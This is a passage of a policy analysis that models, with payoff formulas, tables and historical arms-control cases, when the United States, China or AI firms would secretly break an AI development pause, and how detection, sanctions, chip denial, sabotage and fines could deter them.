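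The result is very different if the chance of catastrophe is zero in every case. Then p* becomes 1 − 1.2/Z, which is 70 percent at Z = 4 and 94 percent at Z = 20, and approaches 100 percent as Z grows. A state whose breakout fails falls back to a safe race in which it still has half of control on average. It loses only the 0.6 that a pause would have saved, however large the prize is.

The next table covers the cases between these two. It keeps the three risks in Gan's proportions, so a 20 percent risk from a race is paired with a 10 percent risk from a lone breakout and a 5 percent risk under the agreement.

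| Chance that a race ends in catastrophe | p* at Z = 4 | p* at Z = 20 | p* for very large Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 94% | 100% |
| 10% | 60% | 86% | 93% |
| 20% | 50% | 78% | 85% |
| 40% | 32% | 62% | 70% |

At Z = 20, a belief that racing is very dangerous raises the tolerable chance of escaping detection from 6 to 38 percent. Few improvements in inspection could make as much difference. It matters that both sides hold this belief because both have to be deterred, and a state's own fear of catastrophe does not protect it if its rival thinks racing is safe.

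The danger must also depend on what states do. If a catastrophe were equally likely whether or not anyone raced, it would reduce every payoff in the same proportion, and p* would again approach 100 percent as the prize grew. A leader who thinks AI will end in catastrophe whatever states do is therefore about as hard to deter as one who thinks it is harmless. Overconfidence in one's own engineers raises the required detection probability less. Suppose a government believes that its secret project would be no more dangerous than the agreement, but still expects an open race to end in catastrophe 40 percent of the time. The required detection probability rises from 32 to 44 percent at Z = 4, and its upper limit only from 70 to 75 percent. Fear of the race that follows detection still restrains the government, although a rival that fears the race even more may prefer not to restart it.

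### Suspicion that the rival is cheating

All these figures assume that a government trusts its rival to comply. Let q be the chance, in the government's view, that the rival is already cheating and will get away with it. Complying is then worth (1 − q)C + qS. Cheating is worth (1 − q)(T − p(T − R)) + qR, because two cheating states end up in a race. Setting one against the other gives

p ≥ p* + (q/(1 − q)) × (R − S)/(T − R).

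The added term is the odds that the rival is cheating, q/(1 − q), multiplied by how much worse it is to wait than to race, (R − S)/(T − R). With Gan's payoffs and a one-in-five suspicion that the rival is cheating, the first factor is 0.25 and the second is 0.4/2.2, or 0.18. The required detection probability rises by 4.5 percentage points, from about 32 to about 36 percent.

Suspicion weakens deterrence more when the prize is large, because a state has more to lose by waiting while its rival wins control. At Z = 20, the same one-in-five suspicion raises the required detection probability from 62 to 75 percent. If the government puts q above 43 percent, it will cheat even when it is certain to be caught, compared with a threshold of 79 percent at Z = 4. Without the danger of catastrophe, the threshold at Z = 20 falls to 6 percent.

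A government can reduce q by watching its rival. Suppose it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the rival has started a covert project, and its monitoring would have had an 80 percent chance of finding such a project by now. If it has found nothing, it should lower its estimate to 5 percent. If the monitoring would have had only a 40 percent chance of finding the project, the estimate should fall to 13 percent.

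### What American and Chinese leaders seem to believe

American leaders describe the prize as very large. On the day Trump said whoever wins in AI wins, Bessent told CNBC that the United States was ahead in the race and "must stay ahead", as Frudd reports in *Bessent* (2026), an article for The Epoch Times. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump had called AI the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). That comparison suggests the prize is enormous, but a single country might not be able to keep it for itself.

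Trump's view of the danger is harder to determine. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA reports that at the November summit he described AI as "almost completely good" with "some bad elements". The next day he told reporters that "it may be too super" and announced the joint guardrails with Xi. KJZZ presents the announcement as a new move and notes that he was under pressure at home over a growing number of technology outages. Frudd reports that he also told Fox News he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

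Xi talks more about risk. He urged AI safeguards at the White House in September while Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In Shenzhen he told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He may well mean it, but a country that is behind gains from any rule that slows the leader, so he would have reason to say this even if he didn't fear a catastrophe. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese buyers have ordered few of the Nvidia chips they are allowed to import because China is building its own chip industry, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. If he is right, Beijing is preparing for a long competition, which it might do whether or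 not Xi fears a catastrophe.

The understanding on military AI is of little help here. It concerns who may order a major attack, and Bessent said it would not affect the competition for supremacy. His speech in New York on 10 November is more relevant. He said the new dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Governments that saw no common danger would have little reason to exchange them. But he has also blamed Chinese models, which he calls dangerous, for AI-based attacks, so the administration probably doesn't put q close to zero.

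Some Americans outside the administration are much more worried. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, published an essay on 22 November warning that humanity could lose control of superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared it and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. Neither would decide whether the United States attempts a breakout, but an agreement meant to last a decade must also deter future governments, one of which might share their fears.

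Public statements are poor evidence of belief, since a leader may exaggerate the gain to win support for spending or play down the danger to reassure investors. Still, Trump's and Bessent's statements fit a Z of 20 better than a Z of 4, and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in a race better than a 40 percent chance. A government with those views would have a p* of 86 percent. If it also saw a one-in-ten chance that its rival was already cheating undetected, p* would rise to 95 percent. Xi's statements don't rule out similar figures for China, though if sincere, they would suggest lower ones.

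### Whether a lead in AI would be decisive

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published before Wang's November essay, makes one of the best-known arguments that AI could be decisive. It distinguishes two levels of military advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance. AI might make this possible by revealing the positions of submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by enabling a defence that stops an enemy's remaining missiles.

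Only a strategic monopoly would count as a decisive advantage here, because a rival that keeps its nuclear weapons can still strike back. This standard is demanding, since a state that could find every submarine but not every mobile launcher would still face retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues argue more broadly that superintelligence would speed up all military research at once, so their argument does not depend on any particular weapon. They compare a country that alone possessed superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Their argument makes a strategic monopoly conceivable but does not show how likely it is. New weapons also have to be built and tested, which takes time and may be visible to a rival even when the research is not.

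A lead may be temporary. In Gan's model, the country that is behind gets 81 percent of its initial progress from copying the leader. If it cheats during a pause and moves ahead, it has nobody left to copy, and its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace at the same level of capability. This is why the leader in his example can restart on schedule and still finish first. This limit does not apply to a leader that cheats, because a leader never depended on copying. A secret project might also give its rivals less to copy than an open one, so its lead could last longer. Gan fitted the 81 percent figure to the AI Futures Project's guesses about how quickly a follower would catch up, so it is not a measurement.

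Research on earlier technologies gives the sceptics some further support. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) cites work finding that states tend to gain power when they adopt a general-purpose technology throughout their economies. Economic growth then pays for military strength, if the state has the organisational capacity to use the technology well. A covert project cannot spread its results through a whole economy and stay secret. If power mostly comes from adoption, a secret lead is worth little until the state reveals it, and by then its rivals can respond. Cyberweapons may be an exception, since a small group could use them without changing the rest of the economy.

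The dispute can be put into the payoffs. Suppose a government thinks that an unanswered breakout has only some chance of bringing full control, and that otherwise it would end up with the half it already had. With Z at 20, the required detection probability is:

| Chance that an unanswered breakout is decisive | p* with Gan's catastrophe risks | p* with no catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 62% | 94% |
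| 50% | 37% | 88% |
| 25% | 7% | 76% |

Doubt that the advantage would be decisive greatly helps deter a government that also fears catastrophe. A breakout doubles the risk to everything the country already has, and only a good chance of full control can make up for that. A government that sees no danger has little to lose by trying, so even if its chance of a decisive advantage is only one in four, the detection probability needed to deter it (p*) is still 76 percent.

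Arguments that AI could give a state a decisive advantage depend on weapons that do not exist, while skeptics rely on assumptions about how fast rivals would copy the technology and on evidence from technologies that developed more slowly. The evidence is too weak for inspectors to assume that a rival will doubt it could gain such an advantage.

### Making the agreement worth more

The gain from cheating also shrinks if complying becomes more valuable. Raising C lowers G and raises L by the same amount, so p* falls by the increase divided by T − R. In Gan's example, adding 0.35 to the value of complying lowers the required detection probability from 32 to 16 percent, but at Z = 20 the same increase only lowers it from 62 to 58 percent. A fixed payment therefore does little to deter a state that sees AI as decisive. A share in what AI eventually produces would do more, because its value grows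 with the stakes.

A shared benefit deters only if a state would lose it by cheating. If the state could keep the benefit after a successful breakout, T would rise along with C, and the temptation would remain. The form of the benefit also matters, because a state could use chips or advanced models in a covert project and make it more likely to work, while new medicines are fairly safe to share.

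Gan suggests that the agreement could avoid some of these difficulties by committing both countries to the same amount of safety research and verifying that they do it. In his simulation of a three-year pause, this lowers the chance of catastrophe by about a third. Applying that cut to the 10 percent risk under the agreement brings it down to 6.8 percent, which raises C to 2.6 and lowers p* from 32 to 27 percent. The effect is modest, but it lasts as the prize grows, because a safer agreement protects whatever control each side holds. The upper limit on p* falls from 70 to 67 percent. These estimates assume that a state that breaks out loses the benefit of the extra safety work, but it might keep much of what it had learned.

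How the agreement divides its benefits can matter as much as their total. If one country would hold 60 percent of control instead of half, both under the agreement and in a race, the detection probability needed to deter it (p*) falls to 17 percent, while its rival's rises to 43 percent. Monitoring that applies equally to both must meet the higher figure, so an unequal agreement needs a higher chance of detecting cheating.

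The leader, however, may not accept an equal agreement. Suppose it would win an open race 80 percent of the time. With Aarne and Petrie's other numbers, racing is then worth 1.08 to the leader, compared with 1 for an equal agreement. (It would accept equality if it put the chance of catastrophe above 17 percent.) Aarne and Petrie suggest that the country behind could offer concessions. If that country transfers 0.1, the leader gets 1.1 from the agreement and has a reason to sign. But the leader would lose only 0.02 if it were caught cheating and the race resumed, so deterring it would require a 93 percent chance of detection. Persuading the leader to join is therefore not enough to make it comply. With a transfer of 0.21, the required chance of detection, p*, falls to 52 percent for both countries, and the country behind still gets 0.79, compared with 0.27 from a race.

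By these numbers, China, which is behind, could offer the United States a good deal without ending up worse off. But Xi's public offers have gone to other countries. The Daily Jagran reports that in a July speech in Shanghai he said AI should not be a "solo performance by a single country" and promised to help developing nations build their own capabilities. He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. These offers may improve China's relations with those countries, but they give the United States little reason to value an agreement more.

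## The cost of being caught

The loss from being caught, L, depends on how other governments respond once they discover a violation. In a January 1961 article, published while diplomats were working on how to detect secret nuclear tests, the strategist Fred Iklé argued that a state will cheat even under excellent inspection if it thinks it can discourage, circumvent or absorb the response.

### Restoring the balance or punishing the violator

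Iklé's *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), written at the RAND Corporation, sorts the possible consequences of being caught into four groups. World opinion may turn against the violator. The injured country may react politically, take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, or go further.

Iklé doubted that restoration alone would deter a violator, who might gain if undetected and would be no worse off if caught. He summed up this attitude as "heads you lose, tails we're even", as Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* In the formula, L is then zero and no detection probability is high enough to deter. Restarting an AI race is a form of restoration, but in Gan's example the violator loses 1.5 from it because both countries value the agreement well above a race. Iklé's objection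 applies in full to a state that barely prefers the agreement.

Punishment that goes beyond restoration should deter better. But Iklé warned that the injured country would have to make a "double sacrifice", paying more for defence and accepting the risk of a faster arms race. The main responses to an AI breakout differ in what they demand of the punisher and in what they do to the violator's gain:

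| Response | Who must act | Main cost to the punisher | Effect on the violator's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Any government with proof | Revealing intelligence sources | None |
| Sanctions | Many trading partners | Lost trade | None |
| Chip denial | A few suppliers and their governments | Lost sales | Slows later growth |
| Restarting the race | The rival alone | Money and a higher risk of catastrophe | Turns a sure win into a contest |
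| Sabotage | The rival's intelligence services | Retaliation in kind | Delays or destroys the project |
| Military strikes | The rival's armed forces | Possible nuclear war | Destroys computers, but not copies of a model kept elsewhere |

### What happened after four violations

Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) examined four cases for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and reached bleak conclusions in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*.

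The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men after the First World War. In 1920 the Allies threatened to occupy German territory, and Germany quickly met most of their demands. A threat to occupy the Ruhr also worked the following year. In December 1924 Allied inspectors reported that Germany was rebuilding its general staff, training volunteers and holding surplus equipment. By then Britain had tired of enforcing the treaty, and France was becoming less willing to enforce it. The Allies signed a security pact with Germany in 1925, began to pull troops out of the Rhineland and disbanded the inspectorate in January 1927.

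When Hitler openly renounced the limits in March 1935, the Allies only protested. Three months later Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy up to 35 percent the size of Britain's. Germany had broken the treaty and got better terms, so L was negative. In 1936 German troops marched into the Rhineland. Koch and colleagues report that historians agree French or British forces could have driven them out quickly, but the French greatly overestimated German strength. A government with a secret AI project could bluff similarly, since outsiders would struggle to judge what its models can do.

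In 1983 the United States found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometres from the nearest Soviet border. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed early-warning radars only at the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. American officials had thought this violation very unlikely because they were almost certain to detect it. The Soviet government built the radar anyway because it expected a response it could tolerate. For six years the United States insisted that the Soviets dismantle the radar completely, and in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed. This is the only one of the four cases that ended peacefully in compliance. Compliance took a change of Soviet leader, and the United States could safely wait for it because one radar would not make the Soviet Union unbeatable.

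Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and longer-range missiles after the Gulf War of 1991. It filed false declarations and obstructed inspectors, while several members of the United Nations Security Council grew keen to trade with it again. Koch and colleagues judge that American and British air strikes in 1998 made things worse. After the invasion of 2003, the victors discovered that Iraq had destroyed nearly all the banned weapons, most of them soon after 1991. The heaviest penalty in the four cases fell on a state that had disarmed but refused to prove it. If a government expects punishment whether or not it disarms, the threat gives it no reason to disarm.

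North Korea agreed in 1994 to keep its nuclear commitments in return for economic and energy aid. The United States learned in 2002 that North Korea was secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. It made a similar deal in 2005. After North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, the UN Security Council ordered it to end its nuclear programme, while the United States offered further concessions. North Korea tested again in 2009.

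Koch and colleagues think the most important factor may be which side cares more. In three of the four cases, the violator generally had more at stake than the states trying to enforce the agreement. They also find that the threat of military action was often the most effective inducement, that two-party agreements are easier to enforce than larger ones, and that deterring a determined violator is "perhaps nearly impossible".

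Britain in 1927 could tell itself that a few hidden German weapons did not matter much, but a state whose rival is close to a decisive AI advantage has everything at stake. Its resolve should therefore be at least as strong as the violator's. This would help deter an AI breakout only if the state recognises the danger while it can still act.

The wider record also looks better. Koch and colleagues concede that their sample may seem skewed because all four cases involve violations, but reply that agreements nobody violated are rare. Roberts counts more than 30 arms control measures that the United States joined in the four decades after Iklé wrote, and infers that cheating had not been bad enough to put presidents off signing them. Many states complied, and treaties acquired standing bodies to investigate complaints. Robert Gallucci, the American negotiator with North Korea, said sanctions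 were instrumental in getting North Korean leaders to make the decisions Washington wanted. Chayes (2021), in *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, judges that verification provided some deterrence and some reassurance for much of the Cold War, though on a very limited basis. A book from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, adds that governments sometimes used doubts about verification as an excuse to avoid limits they did not want.

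Roberts is less optimistic about what happens once a state has cheated. He finds few cases in which others restored compliance without a change of regime. Neither account yields a success rate for deterrence, because nobody can count the violations that fear of punishment prevented. The cases are better evidence about those doing the punishing, who often disagreed among themselves and lost interest within a few years.

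### Exposure, sanctions and chip denial

Exposing a violation publicly is the easiest response. Iklé expected it to achieve little because "one reason world opinion is so impotent is that memory is so short". German violations support his view. In December 1926 Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, described them at length in parliament, including secret military cooperation with the Soviet Union, but the Allies still withdrew from the Rhineland on schedule.

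Other states also have to believe the accuser. In the 1980s the United States failed to convince its allies that the Soviet Union and its clients were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and Roberts thinks this damaged US credibility for years. He adds that other governments find it easier to argue about evidence than to join in punishing anyone. Evidence of an AI breakout might consist of power readings and an informer's account of a training run, which governments could easily dispute. Exposure could even benefit a violator by persuading smaller countries that it was about to win. Exposure matters mainly because it can help persuade other states to join in heavier penalties.

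Sanctions need many participants, and the Security Council could not order them against the United States or China, the states that matter most here, because both have a veto. Outside the Council, countries tend to punish only violations that threaten them. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's weapons and East Asian governments took little interest in Iraq's. A decisive AI advantage would threaten everyone, but a small country might still prefer good relations with the likely winner. Iklé expected sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones.

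Suppose sanctions would lower the violator's payoff by 0.5 in Gan's units, on top of a restarted race. If full control is worth 4 (Z = 4), the required detection probability falls from 32 to 26 percent. If control is worth 20, it falls only from 62 to 59 percent. Sanctions also take time to have their full effect. A penalty of 0.1 a year adds up to 0.5 after five years, but a violator that gains a decisive advantage after one year loses only 0.1 and can then force the others to lift the sanctions.

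Denying a violator chips would more directly limit the AI advantage it seeks. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that few companies would have to take part. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips. The paper concludes that states could halt production if they had to. Its subject is control of new chips rather than penalties, but the same suppliers could cut off a violator.

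A state cut off from new chips would keep the ones it already has. In Gan's scenario, computing capacity doubles every six months, so a state that received no new chips for a year would have a quarter of the computing it would otherwise have had. Gan assumes that research would then go half as fast. Such a cut-off could decide a race lasting several years, but would do little to stop a covert project that needed only a few more months.

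The threat is also lopsided, because the United States has great influence over the main suppliers and China could not easily organise a cut-off against it. Washington cannot, however, threaten China with the American chip controls it already faces. An agreement could relax those controls so that China would have something to lose, but the extra chips could end up in a covert project. The threat will weaken anyway if China succeeds in building its own chip industry.

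### Restarting the race

The rival can restart the race without anyone's help, so this penalty does not depend on a coalition. But the threat is credible only if the rival prefers racing to waiting, and Gan shows that it does when

(1 − p₂)χZ > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁)Y.

All the values are those of the country that has to respond:

- p₁ and p₂ are the chances of catastrophe when one country advances and when both do. They have nothing to do with the detection probability p.
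- χ (the Greek letter chi) is the country's share of control in a contested race.
- Z and Y are, as before, the values of full control and of survival.
- c is the cost of an active AI programme, and d is the cost of pausing.

The left side is the control the country can expect to win back by restarting, allowing for the chance that nobody survives. The right side is the extra cost of racing plus the extra danger to the country's survival. In Gan's example, the left side is 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, so the threat is credible, though not by a large margin.

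Fear of catastrophe helps deter cheating, but it also makes the rival less willing to respond. With the other values unchanged, the rival will not restart if it thinks a race has more than a 53 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A violator that knew the rival would not restart could break out openly. If control is worth 20 to the rival, the threshold rises to 87 percent.

The threat also weakens as the violator pulls ahead. Gan assumes that restarting in time returns both countries to an even contest. Suppose instead that the violator keeps a head start, although the agreement would still have divided control equally. The head start raises its payoff when caught and leaves its rival with less reason to restart. Treating each country's share of control as its chance of winning, the required detection probability is:

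| Violator's chance of winning the restarted race | p* at Z = 4 | p* at Z = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32% | 62% |
| 60% | 36% | 70% |
| 70% | None is high enough | 81% |
| 80% | None is high enough | 95% |
| 90% | None is high enough | None is high enough |

At Z = 4, deterrence fails when the rival's chance of winning falls below one third, because the rival would then rather wait than race. At Z = 20, the rival would still race even with a 10 percent chance of winning, but deterrence fails when the violator's chance of winning exceeds about 83 percent, because the violator then prefers the race to the agreement and loses nothing by being caught.

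Governments can avoid this problem only by responding early or by adding penalties that reduce the violator's head start. The second option is not available in Gan's model, which includes no further punishments once a state has broken out.

### Sabotage and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues propose targeting the head start directly. Under their doctrine of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that seeks sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that sabotage is relatively easy and that the major AI powers already face this threat, with or without a treaty.

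The name recalls the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, which deters an attack by threatening to punish it afterward. Sabotage is instead meant to take away what the violator hoped to gain.

Sabotage is good at stopping covert projects but, on its own, poor at deterring them. Suppose a rival finds a covert project early, wrecks it and otherwise leaves the agreement in place. The violator loses only the money it spent, which is 0.6 in Gan's example. Deterrence then requires a detection probability of 54 percent at Z = 4 and 91 percent at Z = 20, compared with 32 and 62 percent when detection restarts the race. Iklé's "tails we're even" describes this case closely. A state that loses nothing but the project can also try again. If its rival has a 70 percent chance of finding and wrecking each attempt, the state has a 66 percent chance of getting away with at least one of three attempts.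 Sabotage therefore deters best when another penalty comes with it, such as the loss of legal computing capacity.

The best-known objection is that a state cannot sabotage what it cannot see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary, gives four reasons why one country might misjudge another's progress:

- Chips, computing power and data centres are easy to count but do not measure better algorithms. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised American officials partly because its developers had needed far less computing than they expected.
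- A breakthrough could come faster than an intelligence service can recognise it.
- Many laboratories at many sites may share the work. American agencies would find Chinese laboratories especially hard to penetrate.
- Spies who watch a rival's project can also steal from it, and the rival may treat their presence as an attack.

An agency might miss a new kind of model, or it might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. Each side would also know that the other might strike on a false alarm, which would give both a reason to strike first.

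Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated part of this. They want governments to open data centres to outside scrutiny, agree on a clear ladder of escalation, and distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only run consumer services. They suggest that AI could help with verification later, when dangerous work might need fewer chips. According to the commentary, such tools do not exist yet and may arrive too late. The commentary still describes the doctrine as a necessary starting point that could work if states got better at observing each other.

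An agreement would solve some of the problem that the commentary describes, because analysts would rely less on judging how close a rival is to superintelligence. Any undeclared data centre would be a violation, whatever went on inside it, and inspectors could visit the declared ones. Secret progress in algorithms would still be hard to detect.

Mistakes matter more for sabotage than for other penalties because nobody can undo sabotage. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its rival is cheating, and then receives a warning that is ten times as likely if the rival is cheating as if it is not. The chance of cheating rises to 34 percent, so a government that attacked on such warnings would hit a complying state about two times in three. The government could instead use the warning to demand an inspection at little risk, and a refusal would be further evidence of cheating.

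### Limits on punishing a nuclear power

Military strikes could destroy a data centre for certain if the attacker knew its location, so they require better evidence than other penalties do. A government can impose sanctions if it knows only that a covert project exists.

The larger obstacle is retaliation. The threat to occupy the Ruhr worked because Germany was too weak to resist, and the coalition that invaded Iraq did not face a nuclear arsenal. Roberts notes that when Iklé was writing, mutual assured destruction already ruled out punitive military action against the Soviet Union. Nobody can occupy the United States or China, or seize their assets or shut them down as a court can do to a company. A limited attack on a remote data centre might not lead to nuclear war, since the victim would also risk destruction, but neither side could be sure. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building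 data centres far from cities, which would save lives in an attack but would also make states more willing to consider attacking, including on a false alarm.

Even the harshest possible penalty can lower the required detection probability only to a limit. In Gan's example, the worst outcome for a violator is to pay for its secret programme and then lose everything it values, a payoff of −0.8. If every detected breakout ended that way, the required detection probability would be 18 percent at Z = 4 and 38 percent at Z = 20. A state that valued the prize highly enough would still take the gamble if it had a good chance of not being caught. No government would carry out such a threat anyway, because it would also lose everything it values.

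The credible penalties are much smaller. By the time a violation is discovered, the harm is already under way, and the injured country will consider what punishment can still achieve. It has good reason to cut off chips or sabotage a project, because these steps improve its own chance of winning the race. Broad trade sanctions hurt both sides and do less to change the outcome, so a government is likely to be more willing to threaten them than to impose them. It could make the threat more credible by passing laws that apply the sanctions automatically, but this would make false alarms more dangerous.

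All these penalties shrink as the violator gets closer to a decisive advantage, which by definition would put it beyond punishment. If the violator can block cyberattacks and find its rival's submarines, the rival can no longer threaten sabotage or strikes with much confidence. Its trading partners may decide to make a deal with it rather than impose sanctions. The United States made concessions to North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, even though the weapon it tested fell far short of a decisive advantage.

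### Enforcement ladders and computers within reach

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose escalating responses, starting with export controls on AI chips and the equipment to make them. Sanctions, visa bans and other ordinary forms of pressure come next. If these fail, coalition members may disrupt the forbidden project, and supporters of the plan would go as far as destroying data centres.

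The ladder works best against third countries. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its executive council. Together they could put enormous pressure on almost any other state. But if one of them cheated, the other would have to enforce the agreement against a fellow member of the council, with whatever help it could find.

The draft rests on the belief that superintelligence built with current methods could well kill everyone. By Gan's condition, a government that firmly believed this would not restart a race, since racing would be nearly as bad for it as losing. Its credible threats are therefore sabotage and force, which may explain why the ladder escalates to them. The ladder is less convincing if the two leading powers disagree about the danger, because a violator that thinks superintelligence is safe may doubt that anyone would risk war to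 stop it.

In Plan A, the scenario in which the United States and China pause AI development in 2035, each side would keep its newest computers on territory the other could reach, so the penalty would be prepared in advance. If one country broke the agreement, the other could destroy those computers without attacking the violator's heartland. This response would need no coalition, and it would remove part of the violator's gain as well as punishing it. If it cut the violator's chance of winning the restarted race to 30 percent, the required detection probability would fall from 32 to 26 percent at Z = 4, and from 62 to 50 percent at Z = 20.

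These figures assume that only the violator loses its computers, but the violator could destroy its rival's in return. If it also has a hidden stock, this would increase its share of the computing that remains. Suppose each country has 100 units of computing within the other's reach and 20 units safely at home, and the violator has hidden another 10. Before any computers are destroyed, the violator has 130 units against 120, or 52 percent of the total. After both sides destroy what they can reach, it has 30 against 20, or 60 percent. If each country had only 5 units at home, the violator would end up with 75 percent. The more computing the two sides place within each other's reach, the more a small hidden stock helps the violator.

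## Firms compared with states

The main reason to think that AI firms are easier to deter than states is that the United States and China can each shut down a company on its own territory but cannot shut each other down. The usual claim is that firms face larger and more certain penalties. To test this claim, suppose a government has signed an AI agreement and passed a law to carry it out, and a company is considering a secret training run that would break that law.

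### Becker's expected penalty

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard reasoning about penalties in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He assumed that a potential offender compares the gain from an offence with the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. A 10 percent chance of a $1,000 fine and a 50 percent chance of a $200 fine both cost $100 on average, so they should deter equally well unless the offender likes or dislikes risk. Catching people is expensive and raising a fine costs almost nothing, so governments can save money by inspecting rarely and fining heavily. The Munich transport system relies on this logic, which works only while offenders can pay the fine and a court is willing to impose it.

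### Fines in current law

The European Union has the largest fines for developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Article 101*, part of the EU's AI Act, sets the same maximum fine for developers that break the rules intentionally or negligently, withhold documents, or refuse access to a model for evaluation. In the United States, three states have laws on the most advanced models. California passed the first, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with penalties that match New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

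| Law | Maximum penalty | Who can seek it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | State attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general |

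Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws a de facto national standard because the leading developers operate in all three states. But none of the laws limits how much computing a developer may use. They require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements. They cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a training run could use 100 times the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose and still not be covered.

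The penalties are also tiny compared with the harm the laws address. All three laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. California's maximum penalty is $1 million, a thousandth of that damage threshold.

Legislators considered heavier fines. Amendments to California's SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York's original maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). An earlier California bill, which never became law, would have capped penalties at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, those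 caps would have been $100 million and $300 million.

A bill in Congress, H.R. 9925, would add criminal penalties. Anyone who violated an emergency order under it could face up to ten years in prison and a civil penalty of up to $10 million, according to a summary by PRIA, a service that tracks legislation. The bill would also stop U.S. states from creating some new obligations for AI developers.

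### Whether a fine is enough

In September 2026, Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. The same month, Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The following example uses these figures for an imaginary firm.

Suppose a forbidden training run would raise the firm's value by 1 percent, or $14 billion. The largest possible EU fine is 3 percent of $70 billion, or $2.1 billion. If the firm keeps the gain when caught, the required detection probability is 14/2.1, or 667 percent, so the firm would profit from breaking the rule even if it were certain to be caught. If the firm has to give up the gain and also pay the fine, p* is 14/(14 + 2.1), or 87 percent. Deterring a state whose gain is nearly seven times its loss requires the same detection probability.

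The fine is small partly because it depends on revenue, while the gain depends on what investors expect the firm to earn later. Investors value this firm at 20 times its revenue, so a fine of 3 percent of revenue takes only 0.15 percent of its value. At an older company worth twice its revenue, the same fine would take 1.5 percent. With a 67 percent chance of detection, that fine could deter a violation worth 1 percent of the company's value, even if the company kept the gain.

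Fast growth makes the fine an even weaker deterrent, because the EU calculates it from the previous financial year's turnover. If the firm's turnover that year was only $20 billion, the maximum fine falls to $600 million, and p* rises from 87 to 96 percent even if the firm forfeits the gain if caught. Under California's law, the firm would have to commit 14,000 violations for the maximum penalties to equal the gain.

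Fines alone therefore do not make firms easier to deter than states. A legislature could raise them, but if this firm kept the gain after being caught, deterring it at a 10 percent chance of detection would take a fine of $140 billion, twice its annual revenue. The firm might have to sell shares to pay it, and a government willing to impose that fine would probably also be willing to close the firm.

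### What a government can do to a firm

A government's first advantage in deterring a firm is that it can take away what the firm gained by cheating. It can order the firm to delete a model and stop selling access to it, and send officers to seize the computers if the firm refuses. In the example, this power alone lowers the required detection probability from an impossible level to 87 percent. A state that finds a forbidden model in a rival's data centre could do this only through sabotage or war. A firm might still hide a copy of the model, but if it cannot sell the model openly, it gets much less out of the copy than a state that wants it for cyberattacks or weapons research.

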